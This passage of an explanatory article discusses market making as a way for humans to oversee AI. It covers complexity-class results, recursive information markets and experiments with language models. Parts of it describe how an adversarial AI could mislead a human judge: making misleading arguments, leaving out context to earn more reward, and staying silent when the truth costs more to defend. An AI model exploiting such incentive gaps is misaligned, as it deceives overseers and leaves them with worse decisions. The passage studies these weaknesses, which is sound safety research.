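
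Hubinger realised that the adding argument extends to computer programs. The human looks at the current state of a program, checks what one step does to it, and relies on the predictor's forecast for what happens after that. The human can check the final state directly, so the predictor has to be right about the state one step from the end, then two steps from the end, and so on back to the beginning. With perfect play, the scheme could therefore answer any yes/no question that some program is guaranteed to settle eventually. Computer scientists call this class of problems R, and it is much larger than PSPACE, the class OpenAI reached with ordinary debate.

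The proof needs pointers, which are short labels for texts too long for anyone to read. With pointers, the human can check one small part of an enormous record. Without them, Hubinger's proof reaches only EXP, the problems that a computer can solve in an exponential number of steps. The human can still refer to a particular step by number, because even $2^{100}$ has only 31 digits. Hubinger soon showed in *Weak HCH accesses EXP* that amplification, which trains a model to imitate a human who can consult that model, also reaches EXP without pointers.

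Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate, finds such comparisons useful because a method that reaches harder problems should give people more help noticing an AI's mistakes. But he doubts that R is the right answer for market making. The proof leaves out the practical limit on available human data, and he expects a more realistic version to give a smaller class. He also thinks a proof matters for safety only if it still works when the human is a black box, which designers can question but can't look inside. He called his doubt about R an intuition he hadn't formalised.

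Others questioned how far the proofs apply to real systems. The proofs assume that the predictor has reached the lowest possible loss, which no physical machine could do for problems that would take longer than the age of the universe to solve. Arguments about perfect play may therefore have little bearing on the models that developers can train. Hubinger agreed that the results don't automatically extend to imperfect models and that developers would need guarantees for those models. Complexity classes also describe people poorly, because they concern how fast the work grows as a problem gets bigger, whereas a human has a fixed amount of time and attention. A person can solve a small puzzle of a theoretically hard type but can't multiply a trillion numbers, which is theoretically easy.

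### Rewarding improvement instead of movement

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, extend market making beyond forecasts. Copies of an AI take turns adding information to help a human with a decision. After each message, the human notes what they would do if it were the last. At the end, they go back and estimate how much each message improved the decision, given everything they now know. If $d_n$ is the decision after message $n$, $U$ is how good a decision turns out to be, and $c_n$ is the cost of the message, the copy that wrote it earns

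$$R_n = \mathbb{E}\big[U(d_n) - U(d_{n-1}) \mid \text{all messages}\big] - c_n.$$

This changes the reward for the detour. Suppose the decision is which probability to report, sending messages carries no penalty, and the human scores each report by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome.

| Message | Change in belief | Reward for movement | Reward in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
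| Decisive argument alone | 0.5 → 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.37 |
| Misleading argument | 0.5 → 0.1 | 0.4 | −1.39 |
| Correction | 0.1 → 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.76 |
| Misleading argument and correction together | 0.5 → 0.1 → 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.37 |

The detour now earns no more than the direct route, even for an adversary that collects both rewards. But improvement is measured against the human's final belief. If nobody corrects the misleading argument and the human's belief ends at 0.1, that argument earns 0.37.

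Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh use a similar example to show why the human should wait before scoring. A persuasive claim raises the human's probability for some event from 10% to 40%, and further context lowers it to 20%. If the human scores the information immediately, the claim scores 0.31 alone and 0.04 with its context, so the AI does better by leaving the context out. If the human waits until they have seen the context, the claim scores −0.05 and the context scores 0.09. A second copy of the AI therefore has a reason to supply the context if the first leaves it out.

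Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh also show where their method fails. Suppose an AI could give a cheap piece of information that would lead the human to the better choice, but a misleading reply is also cheap, and answering that reply would cost 100. The AI does better by not raising the point, so the human keeps the worse choice. A belief can therefore also be stable and wrong when the truth costs more to defend than to attack. They hope to prove that the loss can never exceed the cost of the defence, but they haven't done so yet. Their paper offers proofs and working software for a related information market, but it doesn't test accuracy.

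### Tests with language models

Holmes (2024) built a toy version of market making in *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making* and found that openly available language models could play both roles. Holmes didn't include the training steps or measure whether the method worked.

The November 2025 experiment in *From Competition to Coordination* ran the full cycle with 16 models and compared the results with known answers. A model gave an answer, its reasoning and a probability. The same model, with different instructions, then argued for whatever would change that probability most. These steps repeated until the last three probabilities were within 0.2 of each other or the model had given ten judgements. The questions covered common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), general knowledge (CommonsenseQA 2.0), everyday moral dilemmas (Scruples), and the commonsense and justice sections of the ETHICS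 test. The baseline was the model's first answer.

| Average change in accuracy, in points | GPT (5 models) | Qwen3 (7 models) | Llama 3 (4 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | +2.7 | +6.1 | +5.0 |
| Scruples | +1.2 | +6.1 | +1.1 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | +1.0 | +6.7 | +0.9 |
| ETHICS, commonsense | +1.8 | +6.1 | +0.7 |
| ETHICS, justice | −1.0 | +10.0 | −0.9 |

Results varied a lot around the averages, and accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and dataset. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen model gained between 11 and 18 points on every dataset, while gpt-oss-120B got slightly worse on four of the five. *From Competition to Coordination* suggests that mid-sized models gain most because they can follow the arguments but still have room to improve. It also reports accuracy up to 8% higher than with debate, although debate sometimes produced a larger gain over its own starting point.

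Some of the improvement over the model's first answer may come simply from giving it another chance to think. The stopping rule was also loose. Forecasts of 0.45, 0.55 and 0.48 would count as settled even though the answer had changed twice.

The probability was the model's own confidence in its answer, not a human's belief, so the experiment didn't test whether the model could forecast what a person would think or whether an adversary could mislead one. The researchers also used prompts instead of training the models on the game's rewards, and assumed that both roles would act in good faith. The experiment therefore shows that some models answer more accurately after arguing with themselves, which is a much weaker result than market making needs. In 2020, Hubinger had suggested a more direct test, which was to train a predictor through market making and see whether it became better than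 the original language model at predicting what people think after hearing the relevant arguments.
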